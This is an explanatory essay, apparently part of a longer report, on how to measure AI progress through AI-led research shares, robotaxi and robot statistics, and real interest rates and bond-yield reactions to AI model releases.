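Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. OpenAI instead uses a milestone, and in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the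 system and set the priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies assessed their own progress. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and these might systematically overrate the work of similar models. OpenAI chose both the definition of an intern and the tests for it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. The direction of any bias could change from year to year, because a company gains from looking close to an automated researcher when it is raising money but may gain from looking further away when it faces regulation.

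The share of work led by AI is also hard to interpret, even if the ratings are honest. Suppose people lead 100 projects at a laboratory, and it gets an AI system that runs 35 small experiments nobody would otherwise have done. If each project counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, although people are doing as much as before. If the 35 experiments are useless, AI research hasn't sped up.

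### Has AI research doubled in speed?

The speed of progress is a better measure. If AI companies made two years of progress every year from October 2026 until the end of 2030, they would make about eight and a half years of progress in four and a quarter years. AI would by then be as capable as the old trend would have made it in early 2035.

The doubling has to last, because companies release models in bursts. Suppose a company's models normally improve by 12 points a year on some test, with two releases that each add six points. If a release due in January comes out in December instead, the models gain 18 points that calendar year and six the next, even though only one launch date has changed. Two years of faster progress, measured by outsiders on tests that the models haven't saturated, would be much more convincing evidence of acceleration.

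Anthropic has said that no sustained doubling had occurred. This is compatible with its 26%, as a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the work Claude leads would have taken people 26% of the total time and now takes none, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, which would raise the speedup, and the time people spend checking Claude's work, which would lower it.

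The software engineer Steve Newman relied on the same law in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025; reposted on the discussion site LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*). In his slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs, even by 2035, because it can't do the parts of the job that need judgement. In his fast scenario, AI runs so many experiments that progress speeds up even though people still have to supply many of the ideas.

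In the replies to *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, two readers disagreed about how much AI could soon speed up AI research. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times as fast, mostly by doing ordinary engineering quickly and cheaply. The other replied that researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power, and that progress depends on knowing which few ideas deserve a large experiment. If so, better engineering might double the researchers' output but wouldn't multiply it by ten. He added that if companies were short of engineers, they would already have hired more.

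The first reader reasonably answered that AI engineers can make experiments use less computing, which eases the constraint his critic worried about, and that they don't have to be expensive. He estimated that running 50 copies of a 2024 model for a quarter of the time would cost about $400,000 a year, which is comparable to salaries at AI companies and probably much less than they would be willing to pay for top employees. But he accepted that a shortage of computing could keep progress from speeding up much, even if the labour became ten times as productive. This is a serious possibility, so a large rise in Anthropic's index could leave the pace of progress nearly unchanged.

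Whether the process feeds on itself depends on a further comparison. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and makes research 30% faster. If the next generation is equally hard to develop, it takes about nine months, and the one after that takes even less. If it is 30% harder, it takes 12 months again. If it is 50% harder, it takes almost 14, and progress slows down despite the help. The feedback is explosive only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. (The growth models with automated research covered earlier depend on the same comparison for the whole economy.)

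A lasting doubling would be strong evidence for the rapid scenario. Suppose the chance of one by the end of 2028 is 5% under slow progress, 15% under moderate and 60% under rapid. On these guesses, a confirmed doubling would raise the economists' probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 48% and cut that of the slow one from 39% to 11%. If no doubling happened, the probability of the rapid scenario would fall to about 7%, and few of the economic indicators could lower it that much so early.

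### Newman's signs of a short timeline

Newman considered the acceleration of AI research the most important sign, but doubted that outsiders could see it, so he listed others that the public could watch. He wanted to know whether AGI was coming within a few years, and defined it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. This is a higher bar than most of the surveys use, but the signs also apply to the rapid scenario.

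| Sign | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving, including on questions without clear right answers | Capability |
| AI does work that needs context from across a company, such as planning a marketing campaign | Capability |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Capability |
| Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal for hours by themselves, come into wide use | Capability and adoption |
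| People give AI longer and longer tasks, and find the results worth the wait and the cost | Capability and adoption |
| Use spreads beyond enthusiasts who rearrange their work around AI | Adoption |
| Larger models again bring improvements in many areas at once | Capability |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing by a similar percentage each year | Investors' expectations |
| At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | Capability |

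If AGI was only a few years away, Newman expected major progress on many of the items on his list in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Even then, he had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years. By late 2026 there was strong evidence of better mathematical reasoning and rising investment, but weaker evidence for the items that best distinguish his two scenarios. His slow scenario also includes ever more impressive results on mathematical tests, with gains limited to tidy problems that have clear right answers, and the 2026 proofs address problems of this kind.

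However, they count against one part of the slow scenario. Newman supposed there that AI would struggle especially to make progress on problems that take people more than a few hours. The Riemann Hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, and Claude supplied key steps of the proof after Alpöge had chosen the approach. A narrower version of the slow scenario remains possible, in which AI can do very long pieces of work, but only where a computer can check the answer.

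Several of the nine signs could have the same cause, so they should not be counted as nine separate pieces of evidence. A single better model could improve reasoning, reduce mistakes and lead more firms to use agents, all in the same month. If five of the signs were independent and each was twice as likely in the rapid scenario as in the others, seeing all five would multiply the odds of the rapid scenario by 32 and raise its probability from 14% to 84%. If all five came from one improvement, they might multiply the odds only by about two, raising the probability to 25%.

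Newman also warned that weak adoption needn't mean slow progress. Regulation and habit could keep AI out of most offices while the AI companies, with fewer such obstacles, used it to develop the next generation. Adoption in the wider economy might then lag until AI was so much more capable than people that firms had a strong incentive to get around the obstacles. However, if firms didn't adopt AI because it couldn't fit into their existing work, that would be evidence against rapid progress, since a highly capable system should adapt to a new workplace much as a new employee does.

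## Robots and driverless vehicles

Newman's signs all concern work that AI does on a computer, but the scenarios also describe machines working in kitchens, in factories and on streets. Physical progress is unusually easy to observe, because anyone can see whether a taxi has a driver. But manufacturers have to build each driverless taxi before it can do a driver's job, so robots may pass the scenarios' tests years before they have much effect on the economy.

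### The physical tests in each scenario

In Karger and colleagues' moderate scenario, a robot can load the dishwasher in any US home at human speed, and a robotaxi can drive anywhere a person can. Neither is possible in their slow scenario. In the rapid scenario, robots can also help in any factory in the world. A robotaxi that could drive anywhere a person can would therefore be evidence against the slow scenario, but it wouldn't help much to distinguish the moderate scenario from the rapid one.

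The survey had a separate question about a household robot that can do four out of five chores. This is more definite than a scenario because nobody has to judge which of three long descriptions fits best, but it still matters how often the robot has to succeed. A robot with an 80% chance of completing each chore would manage at least four of the five in 74% of trials, but if a family gave it all five every day, it would leave an average of one undone each day.

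### Why the economic effect comes later

A company with software that can do bookkeeping could supply it to a million firms within months if it had enough computing power, whereas a company with a robot that can load dishwashers would have to build, deliver and maintain a million robots to reach as many customers.

A robot also has to work many hours a day to pay for itself. Before repairs and electricity, a $30,000 robot that lasts five years would cost about $16 per hour of work if a household used it for an hour a day, but about $1 if a hotel used it for 16 hours a day. Businesses with long hours therefore have a reason to buy robots well before most households do, although the scenarios' clearest tests are about housework.

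Hidden human help can make a machine look more capable than it is. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* notes that most humanoid robots still do specialised jobs and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Robots that each need their own operator save no labour, though they may move the work to a country with lower wages.

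Robotaxis need much less human help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, must file with California's regulator. From July to September 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. At three minutes each, that would be about 8,000 hours of work. Human drivers averaging two rides an hour would have needed about two million hours for the same 4.08 million rides. Waymo must also pay people to clean, charge and repair the cars, but it has clearly removed most of the driving labour.

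### Who counts robots, and what they count

Most figures on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Its best-known figure is for industrial robots, which the federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) defines as reprogrammable machines that move along three or more axes. A typical one is a mechanical arm that welds car bodies. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024.

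The number of robots in use grows more slowly than installations suggest. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*, a Polish newspaper article about the same statistics, reports 603,000 installations and a working stock of almost 5.1 million, up 9%. The stock grew by only about 420,000, so factories must have retired roughly 180,000 older robots.

For humanoids and other service robots, the federation reports sales but not how many units are in use. It collects these numbers from 238 suppliers and doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. Because the sample changes every year, it strongly advises against comparing reports from different years, so the data are hard to use for tracking trends. Kitson (2026) published the humanoid figure a week early in *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, but took it from the federation via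 Reuters, so the article doesn't confirm it independently.

Robotaxi numbers come from official filings, press estimates and company claims. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and at least 1,500 elsewhere. In China, Baidu (2026) reports the number of rides on its own service, Apollo Go.

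| Machines | Latest count | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 603,000 installed in 2025, almost 5.1 million in use | Industry federation |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Partial sample of suppliers |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Partial sample of suppliers |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Partial sample of suppliers |
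| Waymo's US fleet | At least 3,600 cars in September 2026 | Press estimate |
| Waymo rides in California | 1.53 million in September 2026 | Filing with the regulator |
| Apollo Go rides without a driver | 3.2 million from January to March 2026 | Company claim |

The 34 million consumer robots are mostly simple household machines such as vacuum cleaners, which couldn't pass the dishwasher test. The 7,000 humanoids are for commercial and professional use. Neither figure measures how many homes have a robot that does several chores.

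Baidu's claimed 3.2 million rides average 246,000 a week, which is consistent with the 250,000 a week that Baidu and Uber announced in a joint statement. Fleet sizes in China are harder to find. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* mentions more than 1,500 vehicles in Beijing's test zone, but these include delivery vehicles, minibuses and street sweepers. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025.

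Official counts of miles driven can overstate growth in the use of driverless taxis. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing to serve new areas.

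Industrial robot installations are also a poor guide to AI progress, because they depend heavily on investment by carmakers. In 2025 they rose 20% in China but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, where carmakers installed 17% fewer robots. They rose 38% in Brazil, probably because Chinese carmakers were building factories there. These countries had access to much the same technology. US installations rose 12% to almost 38,500, still fewer than in two earlier years.

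The federation expects global installations to grow by about 7% a year after 2026, to 806,000 in 2029. A figure far above that would be interesting, but it won't appear until September 2030 if the federation keeps to the schedule it followed for the 2025 data, which came out in September 2026.

### How close robotaxis are to driving anywhere

By September 2026 Waymo offered driverless rides in 13 metropolitan areas. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five of them within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Adding this to the areas in Bloomberg's breakdown gives roughly 1,700 square miles, about 0.05% of US land area. That percentage understates the service's reach, since many people live in those cities. But Waymo still limits its cars to set areas, which wouldn't be necessary if they could drive anywhere.

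The map can also lag behind the technology, because Waymo needs permission to expand. In August 2026 California's regulator approved an expansion across 18 counties. Waymo's next filing covered 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. But Hubbard points out that this is the area Waymo reports on, and the public data don't show where the rides took place.

How often the cars need help is a better measure of capability. Waymo's remote staff stepped in 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This rate should fall if the cars are quickly getting better at handling surprises, although moving into harder territory could hide the improvement. The collision rate did fall, from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. Both rates come from a regulator every quarter, within about two months, so they could show progress towards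 the moderate scenario's test long before 2030.

Comparing companies is harder. California counts any contact, however minor, as a collision, and by that count Waymo's cars have one about every 270,000 kilometres. In August, Baidu (2026) claimed that its cars had one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres. Most minor collisions don't set off an airbag, so the two figures can't show whose cars are safer.

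### What it would take to replace 1% of driving hours

If 4.5 million Americans drive trucks, vans, buses and taxis for a living, each for 2,000 hours a year, they drive a total of 9 billion hours a year, and 1% of that is 90 million hours.

Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California in September 2026 work out at about 24 per car. If its whole fleet of about 3,700 cars was equally busy, and a human driver would have managed two rides an hour, Waymo was replacing

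3,700 × 24 ÷ 2 × 365 ≈ 16 million hours a year

or 0.18% of paid driving. To reach 1% by the end of 2029, three and a quarter years later, it would have to grow every year by

(1 ÷ 0.18)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 70%

and would need about 20,500 cars.

Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. At that pace the fleet would replace about 0.67% of driving hours by the end of 2029. This estimate puts Waymo's national total at about 2.7 million rides a month. If the 4 million in the title of Herger's post is right, the same growth would bring the share to about 1%. But some passengers would otherwise have walked, driven themselves or stayed at home. If that is true of half the rides, reaching 1% from 2.7 million rides a month would take growth of about 110% a year. Baidu claims 120% for Apollo Go.

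Growth has not been steady either. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August. They recovered to 357,000 in September, only 8% above the April peak, so one company's decision prevented most of the growth it would otherwise have had over that half-year.

An ordinary car factory can make 20,500 cars in a month or two, so building them shouldn't be a problem, but sensors, charging depots and permits could be. Apollo Go already operated in more than two dozen cities when it began testing in London in July 2026, but it still had to put a safety operator in each car and didn't plan to carry the public until 2027. Dubai moved faster. It permitted driverless testing in January 2026, and commercial rides began in March.

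Even if Waymo reached 1% of paid driving, the economic effect would be tiny, because it would replace the equivalent of 45,000 full-time drivers, or 0.03% of the US labour force. Goldman Sachs forecasts a worldwide fleet of about a million robotaxis in 2030, which requires growth of 170% a year from 2025. If a quarter of them were in the United States and as busy as Waymo's, they would replace about 12% of paid driving, equivalent to only 0.3% of the labour force. A fleet of that size would also be compatible with slow AI progress, because a company can run a great many cars that work only in certain cities.

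Humanoid robots are much further from widespread use. Blue-collar workers make up about 13% of the US labour force, or 22 million people, so replacing 1% of them would mean replacing 220,000. If each robot worked two shifts at human speed, that would take 110,000 robots. Even if the United States bought a fifth of all humanoids, worldwide sales would have to grow by about 165% a year, from 7,000 in 2025 to 350,000 in 2029, to supply that many.

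Factories might manage this. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Chinese company UBTech has opened one where humanoids assemble other humanoids. But annual installations of industrial robots took about ten years to double, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and those robots already had paying customers. The federation says humanoids still lack a strong business case, particularly in industry, and that safety standards and the costs of training and maintenance also hold them back.

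### What the survey's respondents assumed about robots

Most of the survey's respondents who departed from the scenario text assumed fast cognitive progress and slow robots. The counts from 2026 make this assumption reasonable, but it may have lowered their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, free cognitive work worth 33% of the economy raises output by 19% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3. If robots also took over enough physical work to bring the total to 80%, output would double. Robots could therefore matter more for growth than office software, because they would remove many of the remaining weak links.

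Robotics matters more for the late 2040s than for 2030. Even if a company demonstrated an excellent robot in 2028, it could hardly build enough of them to change GDP by 2030.

The economists' forecasts for different kinds of work fit this timing. In the rapid scenario, they expect blue-collar workers to make up about 12% of the labour force in 2030, almost the same as in their unconditional forecast. For 2050, they forecast 8% in the rapid scenario and 11% unconditionally. They seem to expect machines to take over a lot of factory and construction work eventually, but very little of it before 2030.

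The economists also expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, a larger share than they forecast without assuming a scenario. This is surprising because the scenario's robots do housework better than most people and should compete with cleaners and kitchen staff. Some economists may not have considered those robots. Others may think that patients and hotel guests will pay extra for human staff, or that displaced office workers will take whatever jobs are left. AI experts expect a smaller rise, to about 50%, and the general public expects a fall to 42%.

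### Would missing robots rule out rapid progress?

The survey's imagined panel could vote "rapid" even if no robot at the end of 2029 can load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar US home, unaided and at human speed. The panel only has to pick the best overall match, and AI could meet the cognitive tests so clearly that robotics looked like an exception. If the rapid scenario instead required every part of its description to come true, the lack of such a robot would be strong evidence against it.

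The table splits the economists' 14% for the rapid scenario into 4% for a world with the robots and 10% for a world without them. For the chance of having no such robot by the end of 2029, it uses 30% in the world with the robots, 95% in the world without them, 75% if progress is moderate and 99% if it is slow. The split and these four probabilities are guesses. The 75% is high because the moderate scenario allows another year for the robot to arrive, and because a panel could vote "moderate" without it.

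| Scenario | Before | No such robot by end of 2029 | Such a robot exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, with robots | 4% | 1% | 18% |
| Rapid, without robots | 10% | 11% | 3% |
| Moderate | 47% | 42% | 76% |
| Slow | 39% | 45% | 2% |

Without the robot, the total probability of rapid progress falls only from 14% to 13%, because most of that 14% was already assigned to the version without robots. If the description were taken literally and the 30% applied to the whole 14%, the probability would fall to about 5%.

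Progress in AI research and progress in robotics are partly linked. AI researchers that can do years of work in days should be able to solve the software problems in robotics, so a lack of good robots is some evidence that such researchers don't exist. But a robot's hands wear out, and engineers have to try it in real kitchens with wet plates and children underfoot, which takes time. If robots had hardly improved, that would be much stronger evidence against a claim that AI had been doing excellent research for three years than against a claim that it had started six months earlier.

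If the robot existed by the end of 2029, the moderate scenario would gain the most probability, because its description already includes such a robot. The slow scenario would be nearly ruled out, and the probability of rapid progress would rise only to about 21%. For a robot to be evidence of rapid rather than moderate progress, it would have to do something that only the rapid scenario describes, such as repairing the plumbing in an unfamiliar house.

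## Interest rates and share prices

Investors can bet on robots they expect before anyone builds them. The price of a 30-year government bond depends on what people expect over the next 30 years, and it changes every working day. If in 2027 investors came to expect rapid AI progress, interest rates could move that same week, years before GDP did.

### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) are the best place to look for signs of rapid AI progress.

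If a nurse becomes convinced that AI will make everyone five times as rich within ten years, she will expect an extra $1,000 to matter much less to her then than it does now. She therefore saves less for retirement and perhaps borrows to renovate her kitchen. If millions of people do the same, there are fewer savings to lend and more people who want to borrow, so real interest rates rise until people save enough to meet the demand for loans.

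People who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years have even less reason to save than people who expect it to make them richer, so both expectations raise real interest rates. We therefore can't tell from a high rate whether people are hopeful or terrified, but the two expectations don't cancel out.

In the simplest version of the model,

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *ρ* is impatience, which includes the chance of not living to spend the money. The curvature parameter *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. Economists usually set *γ* between 0.5 and 5.

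The table sets impatience at 1% a year:

| Expected growth | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The first two growth rates are the surveyed economists' GDP forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Consumption per person grows a little more slowly than GDP because the population also grows. Chow and colleagues were thinking of much faster growth, the 30% a year in the explosive-growth models. At that rate, the real interest rate would be 31% if *γ* is 1.

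These figures assume that everyone is sure what will happen. Rates rise much less if people only think it is possible. Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. If investors decide there is a 20% chance that by then AI will have either killed them or made money pointless, they will pay about 20% less for it. Spread over 30 years, that raises the bond's annual yield by only 0.7 percentage points. For a probability *p* and a bond that matures in *T* years,

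rise in yield ≈ −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

A 50% chance of such an outcome would raise the 30-year yield by 2.3 percentage points, which is a large change but far smaller than a jump to 31%.

### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the theory using professional ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation, from a dataset covering 89 countries. Where they could, they measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were between 0.2 and 1 point higher, with an average of about 0.5.

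Real rates therefore moved in the expected direction, but growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in how they changed, and often only 1% or 2%. Chow and colleagues accept that many other things move interest rates. They also left out cases in which a country's growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because the data are unreliable in turbulent periods. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small revisions, and nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold if people began to expect growth of 10%.

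At that ratio, the 1.3-point difference in growth between the slow and rapid scenarios would raise real rates by about 0.7 points. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose five times as much between the end of 2021 and July 2026, from −0.6% to 2.9% (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). Richter doesn't mention AI, and attributes the rise to the Federal Reserve ending its bond purchases and to investors' worries about inflation and government debt.

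### Yields fell when AI companies released new models

If the argument is right, yields should rise when investors learn that AI is improving faster than they thought. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fell.

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access.

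Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. A result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one, after adjusting for the number of different bonds they tested.

The result is clearer when the dates are split by how forecasters on Metaculus changed their predictions. They moved their median date for the first general AI system closer on 17 of the dates and further away on the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. The probability of a fall that large arising by chance is under 1% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. One release came just after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which could have distorted the average, but leaving out any three dates did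 not change the direction of the result.

The fall is hard to interpret. In a standard economic model with a *γ* of 2, it implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.47 points, which is more than the gap between the economists' growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but those forecasts have rapid progress raising growth. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be strange for investors to see a better AI model and conclude that AI will matter less. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the economic model's assumptions implausible. They conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously.

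It is also odd that yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On average, Metaculus forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around those dates too, though by less than around the other releases.

### How faster growth could come with lower rates

The nurse saved less because she expected to share in the gains, but she should save more if she expects AI to take her job while shareholders get rich. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract. In his model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Shares earn over 20 percentage points a year more than safe assets, up from 6.

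Chow and colleagues had considered several models in which people can't fully insure themselves against losing income, and growth still raised interest rates. But in those models, the people who do most of the saving earn more when the economy grows. Maresca's result depends on AI growing the economy without raising those people's earnings, which is plausible if AI replaces most workers and few of them own shares.

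Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or license, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This pattern would fit Maresca's explanation if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, but it could also reflect other differences between a small number of releases.

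AI could also lower interest rates if most of the gains from it go to rich households. They save a larger share of their income than poor households do, so there would be more money to lend.

Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. With uncertain growth, the formula gains another term:

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g* − ½ × *γ*² × variance of growth

If *γ* is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 3.3% would by itself raise the real rate by 2.6 points. If the standard deviation of growth also rose from almost nothing to 10 percentage points, because AI might bring either a boom or a disaster, the last term would lower the rate by 2.0 points. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty explained very little of the fall in yields around model releases.

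Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point to the government's finances instead. Faster growth brings in more tax, which makes US government debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield on safer debt. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors took full account of it. But if this explained the fall in yields, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that cost.

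Nobody has settled which of these explanations is right, so even the direction of AI's effect on real yields is uncertain. A fall in real yields in 2028 could mean that investors had lost faith in AI or that they had become more worried about what it would do to them.

### Do enough investors hold the view?

Chow and colleagues first argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the low interest rates of the time meant either that AI that would transform the economy was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, or that investors were badly underestimating it. People at AI companies tend to choose the second explanation. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin noted that people in San Francisco were staking tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on a transformation that bond prices didn't reflect.

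The usual reply is that anyone who knows better can make money. A 30-year bond that pays no interest before it matures loses about a quarter of its value when yields rise by one percentage point. A trader who bets against it only has to wait until other investors start expecting superintelligence, not until it arrives.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that everyone on Wall Street is ignoring an obvious fact, but it is weaker if only a few investors are convinced. Investors hold about $32 trillion of tradable US government debt, so those few can't move the price much. They could also run out of money in 2028 even if they are right about 2030. And someone who expects extinction without warning can't profit from a bet on it. Bond yields therefore mostly reflect the views of large, conventional investors, who may be slower than AI researchers to notice a change.

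### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of AI companies and chipmakers are an imperfect measure of AI progress because they depend on who profits from AI as well as on how much AI can do. A chipmaker can become very valuable because its customers have no other supplier, even if AI adds little to growth. If ten companies sold equally good AI systems, competition could pass most of the benefit on to customers, and the companies' shares might hardly rise during a boom. Chow and colleagues add that shares are worthless if everyone dies, that a government might seize the profits, and that the most successful company might not be publicly listed.

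Even for the stock market as a whole, faster growth has an ambiguous effect, because it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. In a simple model,

share price = annual dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If investors discount dividends at 6% a year and expect them to grow by 2%, shares are worth 25 times the annual dividend. Suppose AI raises expected growth to 3%. If *γ* is 1, the discount rate rises by one point too, and shares are still worth 25 times the dividend. If *γ* is 2, the discount rate rises to 8% and the price falls to 20 times the dividend.

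Share prices may have fallen once because investors took AI more seriously. In February 2026 Citrini published an essay describing a hypothetical 2028 in which AI had replaced so many US office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Halperin's interviewer, David Beckworth, recalled that the stock market dropped at about the same time and that some people blamed the essay. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved clearly around the 30 model releases. High share prices could also be a bubble.

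### Real yields in late 2026

The US government's inflation-linked bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German finance site Aktiencheck, lists their yields for 23 November 2026. The last three columns show the growth per person each yield would imply if the simple formula were right and impatience were 1%.

| Maturity | Real yield | Growth if *γ* = 0.5 | Growth if *γ* = 1 | Growth if *γ* = 2 |
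|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.58% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 2.78% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 30 years | 3.19% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

These yields are high by recent standards. A few days earlier, the government had sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest auction yield for that maturity since July 2002, according to Aktiencheck's *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). But the ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly anyone expected AI to transform the economy.

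The 30-year yield is compatible with expected growth of anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%. That range is much wider than the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios, so the level of yields can't distinguish them. Changes in yields are not much more informative. If investors raised their probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, expected growth would rise by about 0.3 points, based on the 0.9-point gap in growth from the GDP section. Yields would rise by the same amount if *γ* is 1 and the extra growth lasted for the life of the bond. But the ten-year real yield rose by 0.25 points between 9 and 13 November 2026. Aktiencheck, in another article titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributed that rise to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

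Several other influences also affect TIPS yields. TIPS compensate their owners for inflation, but high inflation still pushes up their yields if people expect the Federal Reserve to fight it. Heavy government borrowing can also raise yields, because the Treasury has to find more lenders. TIPS make up only 6.8% of tradable US government debt, and Richter notes that they are harder to buy and sell than ordinary bonds. AI companies are borrowing too. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought that demand for money to build data centres was probably already raising interest rates. That increase would be due to AI spending rather than expected growth.

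Yields are more informative about the extreme outcomes. If the ten-year real yield would have been zero without AI, the actual 2.78% would imply a 24% chance that AI kills everyone or makes money pointless within ten years. The implied chance is probably much lower, because real yields were usually above zero before anyone worried about this. The ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point over the year to November 2026. Even if AI caused the whole rise, which is very unlikely, the implied chance would have risen by about 10 percentage points. So investors as a group don't confidently expect such an outcome by 2036, unless Maresca or one of the others is right about why AI might lower rates.

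In March 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, Halperin similarly took the yield as evidence that investors weren't expecting growth of 30%, but said that even 5% would be hard to infer from interest rates. Growth of 5% is well above what the surveyed economists expect in the rapid scenario.

### A measure of what investors believe

A bond yield, unlike GDP or payroll records, depends on what investors expect, so it could rise in 2027 because of AI systems that firms won't use until 2030. But investors learn about AI from the same test results and company announcements as everyone else, so the reaction of yields isn't separate evidence for anyone who has already taken those into account.

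Investors can also be wrong for years. In August 2020 they lent to the US government for 30 years at 1.4%. High inflation soon followed, and by July 2026 the bond was worth about 48 cents on the dollar.
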